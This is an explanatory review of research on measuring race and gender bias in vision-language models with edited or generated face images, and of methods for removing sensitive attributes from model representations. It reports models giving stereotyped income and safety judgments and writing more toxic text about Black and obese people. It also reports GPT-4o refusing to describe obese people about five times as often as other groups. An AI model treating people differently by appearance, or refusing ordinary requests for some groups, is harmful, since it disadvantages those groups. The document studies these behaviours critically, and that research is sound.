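Photographs of different people differ in more than race and gender. Suppose a model ignores faces and adds \$10,000 for anyone wearing a suit. If 60% of the men and 20% of the women in a collection wear suits, the model recommends \$4,000 more for the men on average, and an assessor might wrongly attribute this to their faces. Clothing can also hide the effect of faces. If the model also subtracted \$4,000 for every man's face, the two averages would be equal.

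Comparing only people in suits would control for clothing, but posture, background, lighting and image quality may also differ between groups. An assessor can match photographs only on features that someone has recorded. Editing one photograph into several versions keeps all these features nearly the same. The gap in the original collection still matters because it shows how the model would treat those people in practice, but it doesn't show which features the model responded to.

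### Building the portraits

Chen and colleagues built a data set called FOCUS in this way. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They used Google's Nano Banana Pro editor to make ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of two genders and five races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). This gives 6 × 8 × 10 = 480 images, not counting the source photographs. Every image in a comparison has gone through the editor, so they all contain traces of editing.

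Several checks suggest that the edits mostly worked. The change averaged 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample. Expressions were harder to keep constant, and 12.1% of the versions had a different expression from the most common one for their photograph. Excluding these versions barely changed the ranking of groups in the task most likely to depend on expression, in which the model is asked whom it would feel comfortable approaching.

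### Choosing between two faces

The benchmark built on these images, REFLECT, has three tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model sees two versions of the same photograph and must pick who appears to have a higher income, who appears more educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions ("perceived safety"). Each photograph has ten versions, which make 45 pairs, so the 48 photographs give 2,160 pairs per question.

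A model may favour whichever image comes first, so Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and kept a comparison only if the model chose the same version both times. This rule removed 19.2% of the 6,480 comparisons, mostly because of refusals. It removed 13.4% of comparisons for income, 9.4% for education and 35.0% for perceived safety. For safety, the share of comparisons kept differed between races by about 11 percentage points, so those results are less representative.

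Discarding inconsistent answers can exaggerate a preference. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs and picks the man in both orders 40 times, the woman in both orders 20 times, and whichever image comes first 40 times. Dropping the inconsistent pairs gives men 67% of the wins, while counting them as ties (half a win each) gives men 60%. The effect was probably small here, because inconsistent answers made up about 2% of all comparisons.

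#### Working out a win rate

Chen and colleagues define a group's win rate as

$$\text{WinRate}(g)=\frac{\text{comparisons in which the chosen image belongs to }g}{\text{comparisons with at least one image from }g}$$

Suppose all 45 comparisons for one photograph are kept. Of these, 25 pair a man with a woman, 10 pair two men and 10 pair two women. If the model chooses the man in 20 of the 25 mixed pairs, the men's win rate is $(20+10)/(25+10)$, or 86%. This overstates the preference, because a man always wins when both images show men. A model with no preference would still give men $(12.5+10)/35$, or 64%. Using only the mixed pairs gives 20/25, or 80%, which can be compared directly with 50%. Chen and colleagues use only mixed pairs when they report gender effects, comparing men and women of the same race.

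To summarise all ten groups, they calculate the win rate $w_{ij}$ of each group $i$ against each other group $j$ and average its distance from an even split:

$$\frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\left|w_{ij}-0.5\right|$$

The result is 0 if every pair of groups splits evenly and 0.5 if one group always wins. A model that chose at random for each of the 48 photographs would score about 0.06.

| Model | Income | Education | Perceived safety |
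|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.434 | 0.423 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5 | 0.418 | 0.393 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.391 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Qwen-3-VL-Plus | 0.380 | 0.246 | 0.290 |

For Gemini, the favoured group won about 93% of the time on income and 68% on perceived safety. The models favoured men on income and women on perceived safety. On income, Black women often lost to almost every other group, while White men often won.

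These preferences are far too strong to be chance, but they may not reveal how the models would treat people. The prompt describes an academic study of stereotypes and includes the instruction to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others based on appearance". A model that had learned the common stereotypes could give the same answers. Win rates also measure how consistent a preference is, not how large, so men would win every time even if a model always estimated the man's income to be just one dollar higher.

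### Judging one face at a time

In the multiple-choice task, the model sees one portrait and picks one of six salary brackets or one of four levels of education. The prompt asks for a judgment based only on appearance and doesn't mention society's views. The models put men in higher salary brackets than women, and most other races in lower brackets than White people. On education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men. (DeepSeek-VL2, the fifth model, mostly repeated the same option.)

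The average gaps are less certain than these patterns suggest. When Chen and colleagues resampled the source photographs, the 95% interval excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question for the gender gap, and in four for the race gap.

They also repeated the task on 12 photographs with a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 image model. Disparities appeared with both editors, but their direction sometimes changed. For Gemini and Qwen, the gender gap in salary had the same sign with both editors in only half the cases, which is no better than chance. Gaps for a single occupation may therefore depend on how the editor draws a man or a woman.

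#### Comparison with ordinary photographs

To see how much uncontrolled context matters, Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's multiple-choice answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a benchmark of ordinary photographs by Huang and colleagues. They measured how far each group's distribution of answers $p_g$ lies from the overall distribution $p$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_g+p)$$

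If there were only two brackets, and a model put 60% of one group but 50% of all people in the upper bracket, the divergence would be about 0.007 bits. The divergence can never exceed 1 bit, so the published figures below must be scaled up, and only their relative sizes are informative.

| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.472 | 4.168 | 4.017 | 0.824 |
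| Men | 11.691 | 4.744 | 7.049 | 0.831 |
| White | 6.839 | 2.623 | 9.538 | 0.502 |
| Black | 19.426 | 3.932 | 2.488 | 4.938 |
| Asian | 12.577 | 3.051 | 7.519 | 2.134 |
| Latino | 11.534 | 4.719 | 0.948 | 2.704 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.823 | 2.098 | 0.138 | 0.443 |

The salary divergence was lower in FOCUS for every group, falling from 19.426 to 3.932 for Black people. This is consistent with clothing and settings causing much of the difference in the ordinary photographs. The education divergence, however, rose for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people, from 2.488 to 4.938 for Black people. In those cases, context may have hidden some of the model's response to faces.

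Both explanations are uncertain because control is not the only difference between the image sets. They also show different people in different scenes, and the mix of occupations may differ between groups in VisBias, whereas in FOCUS it is identical by design. Smaller groups also give higher divergences by chance. A cleaner test would edit each VisBias photograph into all ten versions and compare the model's answers before and after.

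### Recommending a salary

The salary task is closest to a real decision, because the model also receives a biography. Chen and colleagues measure the race gap as

$$\text{Gap}(r)=\left(\frac{\mu_r}{\mu_{White}}-1\right)\times100\%$$

where $\mu_r$ is the mean salary for race $r$. Each race has 800 cases per occupation, since there are 16 portraits and 50 biographies. Here are some invented counts:

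| Recommended salary | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| \$100,000 | 600 | 700 |
| \$120,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Mean | \$105,000 | \$102,500 |

The gap is $102{,}500/105{,}000-1$, or −2.4%. The median salary is \$100,000 for both groups, so comparing medians would show no gap. A few extreme values can also change the mean considerably. If four of the White cases at \$120,000 had received \$2 million instead, the gap would be −10.4%. This matters in practice for CEOs, who had the largest gaps and can have very high salaries.

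Chen and colleagues emphasise that changing only the face can change the recommended salary. Their significance tests show this effect much more clearly for some models than for others. The table gives p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The last column counts how many of each model's 18 tests gave a p-value below 0.05. The tests cover race, gender and their combination in each occupation. About one of the 18 would fall below 0.05 by chance.

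| Model | Race, all occupations | Gender, all occupations | Tests below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | below 0.001 | 0.133 | 11 of 18 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.470 | 0.082 | 6 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.055 | 0.349 | 1 of 18 |

Llama's answers clearly changed with race. Gemini's did so in some occupations, but not in a consistent direction across all six, so the effects could cancel out in the combined test. The evidence for GPT-5 is weak, even though its choices between two faces showed strong preferences. The biography may have reduced the face's influence, but the two tasks also differ in their prompts and types of answer.

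### Larger sets of generated images

FOCUS has only 48 source photographs. Generated images can cover many more people and situations, but usually with less control over the details.

#### PAIRS

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduces PAIRS, a set of 50 scenes created with the image generator Midjourney. Each scene has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. The scenes are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a person in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse. An unbiased model could decline to choose, or it could choose from other clues and give the same answer for all four versions.

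All four models tested were significantly more likely to choose the male-dominated occupation for men than for women. On questions about social status, three of the four tended to rate White people higher, and the difference was significant for two. On questions such as whether someone was a burglar or a homeowner, answers did not differ significantly by race, but with only ten such scenes, the test could easily miss a modest effect.

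In free text, by contrast, Fraser and Kiritchenko found clear biases against Black men or women in three of the same ten scenes, such as more frequent references to crime. In one model's stories, a Black male runner came from a low-income neighbourhood, while a White female runner had successful parents and attended a private school. They also point out that an unbiased story is harder to define than an unbiased answer. Ignoring race altogether would rule out stories about discrimination, but an invented story of hardship may repeat a stereotype.

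#### SocialCounterfactuals

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale in *SocialCounterfactuals*. They wrote captions for 260 occupations, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", combining two attributes at a time from race, gender and physical characteristics such as old age or obesity. A diffusion model generated all the images in a set together, keeping the scenes similar by sharing attention maps, which link words in the caption to areas of the picture. They generated 100 candidates per caption and used CLIP to remove images that didn't fit their captions or resemble the rest of their set, which left 170,832 image-text pairs. In a sample of race and gender sets, the last filter raised the share of accurate images from 90.8% to 97.5%.

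Before that filter, error rates differed between groups. In an earlier version of the work, *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023), 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women did not show a woman, while all of the images meant to show Middle Eastern men showed a man. Such errors can make bias look smaller than it is. If a model recommended \$5,000 less for women, but 12% of the images labeled as women showed men, the measured gap would be only \$4,400.

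The audit tested six models that search for images matching a text. Given a neutral query such as "a construction worker", each model retrieved as many images as there were groups, which is 12 for race and gender. The score, MaxSkew, is the largest value over all groups of

$$\ln\frac{\text{group's share of the retrieved images}}{\text{share it should have}}$$

If three of the 12 images show Indian men, their share is 3/12 instead of 1/12, and the score is $\ln3$, or 1.10. On a test set of occupations, the average score was 1.02 for CLIP, 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for ALIP.

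Howard, Madasu and colleagues conclude that all six models were significantly skewed, but chance alone produces high scores on this measure. Drawing 12 images at random from 12 equally common groups gives an average of about 1.02, because some group nearly always appears more than once. Of these three averages, only ALIP's is clearly higher. The score also doesn't show whether the same group is favoured each time. The breakdown for doctors is more informative: one model strongly favoured Asian men, and three others favoured Indian men. (The researchers also used the images to fine-tune models, which is a separate use from auditing.)

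#### What models write about the same images

In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used these images to test models that write text. They collected more than 57 million responses from five open models and a smaller number from GPT-4o. The prompts asked for descriptions, stories or keywords and did not mention race, gender or appearance. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1. For each set of matched images, the researchers then subtracted the lowest response score from the highest.

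Most differences were small, but some were large. When LLaVA-13b listed a person's characteristics, the average difference for sets that varied gender and physical characteristics was 0.20, and one set in ten had a difference of about 0.39 or more. The difference is never negative and tends to grow with the number of images in a set. Sets that varied race and physical characteristics had 30 images instead of 10 or 12, which may partly explain their higher scores.

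Comparing which groups received the most toxic text is therefore more useful. Among the race and gender sets with the largest differences, Black people received the highest toxicity score in 40 to 50% of cases, although they appeared in only two of the 12 images. Obese people received it in 60 to 80% of the corresponding cases, while appearing in two of ten images. The models also produced their most toxic text about Black people when Howard, Fraser and colleagues used real photographs, though these were not matched.

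When the same models rated people's job performance or desirability as a candidate, they gave most groups similar scores but tended to rate obese people lower. GPT-4o's text was less toxic, but it refused to describe obese people 4 to 6% of the time, about five times as often as for other groups. Refusals can thus make a model look less biased while creating another difference in treatment.

Some of the bias probably comes from the language model inside each system. The researchers replaced the picture with a written description and gave it to the original language model. The sets that produced large toxicity differences with pictures also tended to do so with descriptions (correlations of 0.50 to 0.77).

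#### VIGNETTE

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of people, with more than 150 identities across eight categories, including religion, disability and nationality. The researchers generated pictures of people doing 75 activities, such as cooking or programming, and placed two people side by side. Models then answered questions about what each person was doing, who was better at it, who had a certain trait, and who should be selected for a role.

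This produced more than 30 million paired images from only about 24,000 pictures of individuals, roughly one for each combination of identity, activity and gender. An odd detail in one picture could therefore affect every pair that includes it. Raj and colleagues also deliberately let backgrounds, clothing and lighting vary, because they considered these part of how people recognise some identities, so their results show how models respond to a whole picture rather than to a face alone.

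The three main models often treated the same group differently from one question to the next. For example, they heavily stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people but frequently selected them for roles. Their answers also depended on the other person in the picture. The models judged people from Vietnam or India as struggling more when the other person was from a Western country.

Raj and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and another newer model 100 images of people cooking. These models, too, selected some identities much more often than others, but the identities they selected most often differed from model to model. They are the newest models in any of these audits, but 100 images are too few to estimate rates for so many identities.

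| Data set | Images | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 480 edited photographs | Nearly everything outside the face | Five races, two genders |
| PAIRS | 200 generated images | The scene, with small differences | Two races, two genders |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 170,832 generated images | The scene, with small differences | Six races, two genders, five physical characteristics |
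| VIGNETTE | More than 30 million pairs | The activity, in some pairs | More than 150 identities |

The results depend heavily on the type of question. Forced choices and free text often revealed large differences that numerical ratings did not. Anyone assessing a hiring system for bias should therefore test the type of output the system will produce, because a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

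### Can race or gender change on its own?

All these audits except VIGNETTE try to change race or gender and keep everything else the same. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this approach rests on a misunderstanding of what such categories are. They mainly criticize causal diagrams, but they say that most interpretations of audit studies make the same mistake.

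One example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. A standard causal diagram has one arrow from sex directly to admission and another path from sex to admission through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst changes the applicant's sex and holds the department fixed.

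This calculation requires modularity, the assumption that each causal link can be changed without altering the others. It treats sex as a trait that a person has first and that then causes other things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. On this view, being steered towards some fields may be part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. If so, changing sex while holding all such things fixed no longer compares a woman with a man in the socially relevant sense. They add that a group's social meaning also makes discrimination against it a distinctive wrong, unlike meanness about a physical feature such as shoe size.

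Howard, Fraser and colleagues discuss a related criticism, citing Kohler-Hausmann's earlier work and a 2021 paper by Kasirzadeh and Smart. They agree that nobody can switch a person's race or gender and keep the rest of that person's life the same. But their audit changes images, which have no life history, so they can ask whether a model responds to visible cues that people associate with race or gender.

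This is a good defence of the measurement, but it limits the conclusions because someone still has to decide which cues count. Chen and colleagues change mainly skin and facial features, so their test would miss a model that penalises a headscarf or a hairstyle common among Black women. It would also miss bias based on details in the biography, such as the gaps in paid work discussed earlier.

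## Reducing bias by removing or suppressing parts of a representation

If an audit finds that a model's salary recommendations depend on gender, one possible remedy is to delete or weaken the part of the representation that holds gender. Splitting the representation into shared and modality-specific parts does not necessarily separate sensitive information from the rest, because it sorts information by which modalities it appears in. The portrait-specific part may contain race, which is sensitive, along with lighting, which is harmless. The shared part contains occupation, which is relevant to pay, and also contains gender whenever the biography also reveals it.

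### Attributes that both modalities reveal

The point about gender can be proved. Let $X_1$ be the portrait, $X_2$ the biography and $S$ the gender that both of them show, so that $S=a(X_1)=b(X_2)$ for some functions $a$ and $b$. Let $Z$ be a shared part that accounts for all the dependence between the modalities, which means that the portrait and the biography are independent once $Z$ is known. Then $Z$ determines $S$:

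1. Once $Z$ is known, $a(X_1)$ and $b(X_2)$ are independent, because each depends on only one modality.
2. Both equal $S$, so for any value $s$,
$$P(S=s\mid Z)=P\big(a(X_1)=s,\ b(X_2)=s\mid Z\big)=P(S=s\mid Z)^2$$
3. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so $Z$ makes each value of $S$ either certain or impossible.

The same reasoning gives a bound for shared parts that are not perfect:

$$H(S\mid Z)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid Z)$$

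The left side is the uncertainty about gender that remains once $Z$ is known, and the right side is the dependence between the modalities that $Z$ does not explain. If half the applicants are women, a shared part that completely hides gender must leave at least 1 bit of shared information unexplained. A shared part that meets the Minimum Necessary Information condition leaves none unexplained, so it always reveals gender in this case.

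In the salary example, suppose the portrait and biography both show occupation and gender, while the portrait also shows lighting and the biography also shows a preference for long or short sentences. If these attributes are all independent fair coin flips, the ideal shared part holds occupation and gender. Deleting it would remove gender but also occupation, which the model needs. Keeping only the shared part to ignore appearance would still keep gender.

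With the same training method, removing the names from the biography and making its pronouns neutral leaves only occupation in the shared part. Gender moves to the portrait-specific part, where an assessor can delete it along with the lighting. The CREMA-D results described earlier fit this pattern, since an actor's sex can be both seen and heard, and probes found it most easily in the shared part.

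Anonymising a biography rarely removes all information about gender. When the portrait shows gender and $Z$ explains all the dependence, $Z$ must contain at least as much information about gender as the biography does. If gender can be guessed correctly from the text 90% of the time, $Z$ must contain at least 0.531 bits of information about it, and the minimum falls to 0.029 bits if the guess is correct only 60% of the time.

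Someone therefore has to decide which attributes are sensitive and find out where the model stores them, usually with labels.

### Does disentanglement make predictions fairer?

Before most of the multimodal work, researchers hoped that a representation with one factor per entry would make predictions fairer. Locatello and colleagues tested this on images alone in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*. They reused 12,600 models from their earlier comparison of disentanglement methods on seven data sets. For each model and every pair of factors, they chose one factor as the target and the other as the sensitive factor, then trained a classifier to predict the target from the representation.

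They measured violations of demographic parity with

$$\text{unfairness}(\hat Y)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}TV\big(P(\hat Y),\,P(\hat Y\mid S=s)\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of values of the sensitive factor, and $TV$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose a model places 70% of men and 50% of women in the upper salary band, and there are as many men as women. The overall rate is 60%, so the distance is $\tfrac12(0.1+0.1)=0.1$ for each group, and the unfairness is 0.1, half the gap between the groups.

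Unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven data sets, even though the target and the sensitive factor were independent. Higher scores on five of the six disentanglement measures tended to go with fairer predictions, and the relationship was strongest for DCI disentanglement.

Accuracy explains some of this relationship, because more disentangled representations also tended to give more accurate predictions. To adjust for this, Locatello and colleagues compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. The correlations became weaker but mostly remained. On one data set, SmallNORB, they disappeared for four of the scores, including DCI disentanglement. The study is observational, and a different collection of models might show a different relationship.

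The proof that even an ideal classifier can be unfair uses a small example that fits the portraits well. Suppose applicants come from two equally large groups, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified people wear a badge, but the customary dress of one group covers it. Anyone with a visible badge is certainly qualified, while someone without one has a 1 in 3 chance of being qualified. A classifier that answers "qualified" with these probabilities would label a third of the group with covered badges as qualified and two-thirds of the other group, although half of each group is qualified.

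No representation can fix this, because the photograph does not contain the necessary information. A model can satisfy demographic parity here only by ignoring the badge altogether.

### When the target and the sensitive attribute are correlated

Locatello and colleagues assumed that the target and the sensitive factor are independent, which is rarely true of data about people. Suppose the task is to tell nurses from doctors, half the people are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A component that encoded only occupation would still give 0.278 bits of information about gender.

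Requiring that component to be independent of gender would be costly. Every classifier that used it would have to call the same share $r$ of women and men nurses. The error rate would then be at least

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.8-r|+|0.2-r|\big)\ge 0.3$$

so no such classifier could be more than 70% accurate. A penalty on dependence thus removes information about the target along with information about gender, even if the method works perfectly.

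Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, give the overlap a code of its own. Their variational autoencoder divides an image into four codes:

- $z_Y$ holds information about the target.
- $z_S$ holds information about the sensitive attribute.
- $z_R$ holds what the target and the sensitive attribute have in common.
- $z_X$ holds everything else.

One classifier predicts the target from $z_Y$ and $z_R$, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from $z_S$ and $z_R$. Two opposing classifiers look for leaks by trying to predict the sensitive attribute from $z_Y$ and the target from $z_S$. The encoder's loss includes the term

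$$-\big(H(\hat Y\mid z_S)+H(\hat S\mid z_Y)\big)$$

which is lowest when the opposing classifiers are as uncertain as possible. An opposing classifier that gives a 95% chance that the person is a woman has an entropy of 0.286 bits, while one that gives 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. A further term keeps $z_R$ from absorbing everything, by rewarding $z_Y$ and $z_S$ for adding information that $z_R$ lacks. Training requires labels for both the target and the sensitive attribute.

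The last column of the table gives the smallest demographic-parity gap among the six other methods in the comparison.

| Target and sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap | Best other parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender (CelebA) | 93.9% | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| Over 35, gender (UTKFace) | 82.8% | 0.045 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Dog or cat, fur colour | 78.1% | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
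| Digit, colour | 98.4% | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.092 |

On all four data sets, CAD-VAE was the most accurate method and had the smallest equalized-odds gap, but it never had the smallest demographic-parity gap. Its design makes this expected, because the target classifier still receives $z_R$ and its predictions can therefore differ between groups. Equalized odds allows such differences when the correct answers also differ between groups, but demographic parity does not.

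When the correlation was much stronger, with colour matching the digit 95% of the time, CAD-VAE's accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 80.7% for the next best method. CAD-VAE's CelebA figures differ between versions of the paper. An earlier version (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *CAD-VAE*) gives an accuracy of 92.3% and a parity gap of 0.112, while the figures for the other methods are the same in both versions.

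The code $z_R$ may also contain more than the overlap. When Ma and colleagues replaced both $z_S$ and $z_R$ in a portrait with another person's, the edited image gained make-up or a moustache as appropriate. Replacing $z_S$ alone did not have the same effect. The target was smiling, and a moustache is little help in predicting whether someone is smiling, so $z_R$ seems to contain gender cues that the smile classifier doesn't need but could use.

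### More modalities can mean more leakage

Adding a modality never reduces the information available about a person, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Causality-Inspired Fair Representation Learning for Multimodal Recommendation* that in practice it increases it. They studied recommender systems that use posters, plot summaries and sound to suggest films or short videos. They captured the pattern in each user's choices by combining the representations of the chosen items, then trained classifiers to predict the user's gender, age and occupation. The predictions improved when the classifiers had more items of one modality, and also when they had more modalities.

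Their method, FMMRec, trains two networks for each modality. A filter tries to remove the sensitive information while keeping the rest of the representation, and a second network tries to concentrate the sensitive information. The system then finds two sets of similar users, one from the filtered representations and one from the concentrated ones. It moves each user's vector towards the first set of neighbours and away from the second:

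$$\hat e_u=e_u+\lambda_h\,(\bar h_u-\tilde h_u)$$

Here $\bar h_u$ and $\tilde h_u$ are weighted averages of the two sets of neighbours, and $\lambda_h$ sets the size of the adjustment. A last round of filters removes more of the sensitive information from both user and item vectors.

A filter trained against a classifier can learn to defeat that classifier without removing the information, so the researchers tested the finished vectors with newly trained two-layer networks. The table shows the results for short videos. Recall is the share of relevant items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. The other columns give the area under the curve (AUC) for predicting gender, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

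| Method | Recall | Gender from the user's vector | Gender from the chosen items' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.086 | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| Filter on user vectors only | 0.073 | 0.639 | 0.775 |
| FMMRec | 0.075 | 0.560 | 0.505 |

The simpler filter reduced leakage from the user's vector but not from the item vectors. FMMRec treated both and lowered recall by about 13%. Without the step that separates each modality, gender prediction from the user's vector rose back to 0.759 and recall fell to 0.066, so the separation clearly helped here. FMMRec's advantage was smaller on films, where the simpler filter hid gender in the user's vector slightly better (0.517 compared with 0.522).

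The researchers describe these results as progress towards counterfactual fairness, but the attacking classifiers' low scores are closer to evidence of demographic parity. If a vector is independent of gender, any score computed from it has the same distribution for men and women. The earlier example with four applicants showed that equal distributions do not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

### Switching off features in a sparse autoencoder

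FMMRec and CAD-VAE train new representations. For a large model that already exists, it would be cheaper to find the few internal features that respond to gender and switch them off. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, propose a method of this kind called DebiasLens, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the final vectors that an image or text encoder produces. For images, the training data are 86,744 photographs of faces. This step uses no labels for gender, age or race.
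2. Use labels to find features that are active for at least 90% of one group but do not reach that threshold in any other group. Keep the feature with the highest average activation for each group.
3. Set those features to zero and decode the result, which gives a reconstructed vector $\hat v$.
4. Mix the reconstruction with the original vector $v$:

$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (only the reconstruction), and the recommended value is 0.6.

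The main test was image search with CLIP. For each neutral query, such as "a photo of a CEO", the model retrieved 1,000 faces from a set with equal numbers of men and women. The score is the MaxSkew measure described earlier, multiplied by 100 and averaged over many queries.

At full strength, gender skew for the image encoder fell from 18.8 to 10.5. For a single query, the more common gender would then make up 55.5% of the results instead of 60.3%. The improvement seems substantial, and the natural explanation is that the model lost its gender features.

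#### The random-feature control

An and colleagues also switched off randomly chosen features. The table gives the skew at full strength. Lower values mean a more even balance.

| Skew measured | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

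Random features reduced gender skew to 10.6, so choosing the gender features accounted for only 0.1 of the 8.3-point improvement. At the recommended strength, skew was 14.1 with random features and 13.9 with gender features. Nearly all the improvement must have come from something both versions share, probably the replacement of the original vector with an imperfect reconstruction.

Switching off age features lowered age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 when random features were switched off. Switching off race features lowered race skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6 for random features. Switching off gender features had almost no effect on age or race skew. This is good evidence that the age and race features affect what the search returns, and that the method can work for some attributes even though it adds almost nothing for gender in this encoder.

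The reconstruction can reduce gender skew simply by damaging the vector. The search results then depend less on the query and are closer to a random selection, which is roughly balanced when drawn from a balanced set. Fully random results would have an expected gender skew of only about 2.4, lower than any method in the study achieved. At full strength, the reconstruction reduced accuracy on ImageNette, a test with ten easily recognised kinds of object, from 99.5% to 59.1%. At the recommended strength, accuracy was still 97.5%, but skew also fell less.

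The results for CLIP's text encoder are more encouraging. At the recommended strength, gender skew fell from 16.7 to 7.1, while ImageNette accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.5%. At full strength, gender skew rose back to 13.2. An and colleagues also report that switching off gender features in the text encoder had almost no effect on age or race skew.

#### What remains in the vector

Gender also remained easy to detect in the image vectors. A classifier predicted it with 95.9% accuracy from the original vectors, 95.2% after editing at the recommended strength and 92.7% at full strength. An and colleagues argue that the reconstruction breaks up any single direction that separates the groups, because different images activate different features. But although the edit changes how CLIP ranks images, a predictor trained on the edited vectors could still use the gender information that the classifier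 detected.

#### Models that answer questions

DebiasLens also reduced gender bias in two models that answer questions about images. One measure is the share of prompts for which a model's tendency to answer "yes" differs significantly between pictures of men and women. For LLaVA-1.5, this share fell from 0.62 to 0.50 at the recommended strength, with no loss on a general test of perception and reasoning. For InternVL2, An and colleagues report a reduction of 40 to 50%.

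InternVL2 was also tested on questions whose correct answer is that the picture does not provide enough information. With gender features switched off at full strength, accuracy rose from 83.83% to 87.87% on questions about gender and from 43.11% to 48.51% on questions about age. The published figures for switching off age features are identical. Unless this is a copying error, the match again suggests that the reconstruction mattered more than the choice of feature.

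### Removing a direction

If the reconstruction does the damage, one solution is to use the autoencoder only to find a direction for gender, then remove that direction from the original vector. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, call their version Select-and-Project. It selects the 16 features whose scores differ most between labelled images of men and women, trains a small classifier to predict gender from them, and uses the classifier's weights to combine the features' encoder directions into one axis $v$. It then projects each image vector $x$ so that nothing remains along that axis:

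$$x'=x-\frac{v\cdot x}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

They suggest that single features are too broad to remove because they stand for something like "human and male" or "human and female". Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first for human traits such as hair and the second for gender. Let the male feature point along $(1,1)$ and the female feature along $(1,-1)$. The vector $(3,1)$ is twice the male feature plus the female feature, so removing both leaves $(0,0)$ and loses the information about hair. The difference between the two features is $(0,2)$. Removing only the component of $(3,1)$ along that direction leaves $(3,0)$, which keeps the information about hair but not gender.

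The test used celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the task. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the gender balance of the search results with that of the whole data set. The last column gives the AUC for hair colour in the group where the model does worst.

| Method | KL divergence | MaxSkew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Features off, chosen by difference between groups | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
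| Features off, chosen by a linear probe | 0.260 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Features off, chosen by similarity to text | 0.101 | 0.237 | 0.748 |
| Projection along an ordinary classifier's direction | 0.146 | 0.288 | 0.754 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |

Select-and-Project kept nearly all the accuracy on hair colour. Switching off the same kind of features reduced that accuracy almost to chance, even though this method subtracts the features from the original vector and so avoids the general reconstruction error. Select-and-Project also did better than a projection based on an ordinary linear classifier, so the autoencoder seems to help.

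The claim about fairness is weaker. Bărbălau and colleagues report an improvement of up to 3.2 times over conventional use of sparse autoencoders, but the baseline in that comparison chose features with a linear probe and left the results less balanced than making no change. When both methods selected features by the difference between groups, switching the features off gave a lower KL divergence, and so less bias, than Select-and-Project, whose advantage is that it preserves other information.

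The current method handles only attributes with two values, and each model needs its own autoencoder. Bărbălau and colleagues also warn that reducing one bias may increase another.

#### Editing the query instead of the images

In an image search, one can also remove gender from the text query. The simplest method projects the query vector so that it has no component along the text vectors for phrases that name a gender. This lowered MaxSkew from 0.294 to 0.252 on the celebrity portraits, but raised it from 0.334 to 0.520 on the FairFace collection with queries based on stereotypes. Removing gender from the text leaves the image vectors unchanged, and their other features may still correlate with gender.

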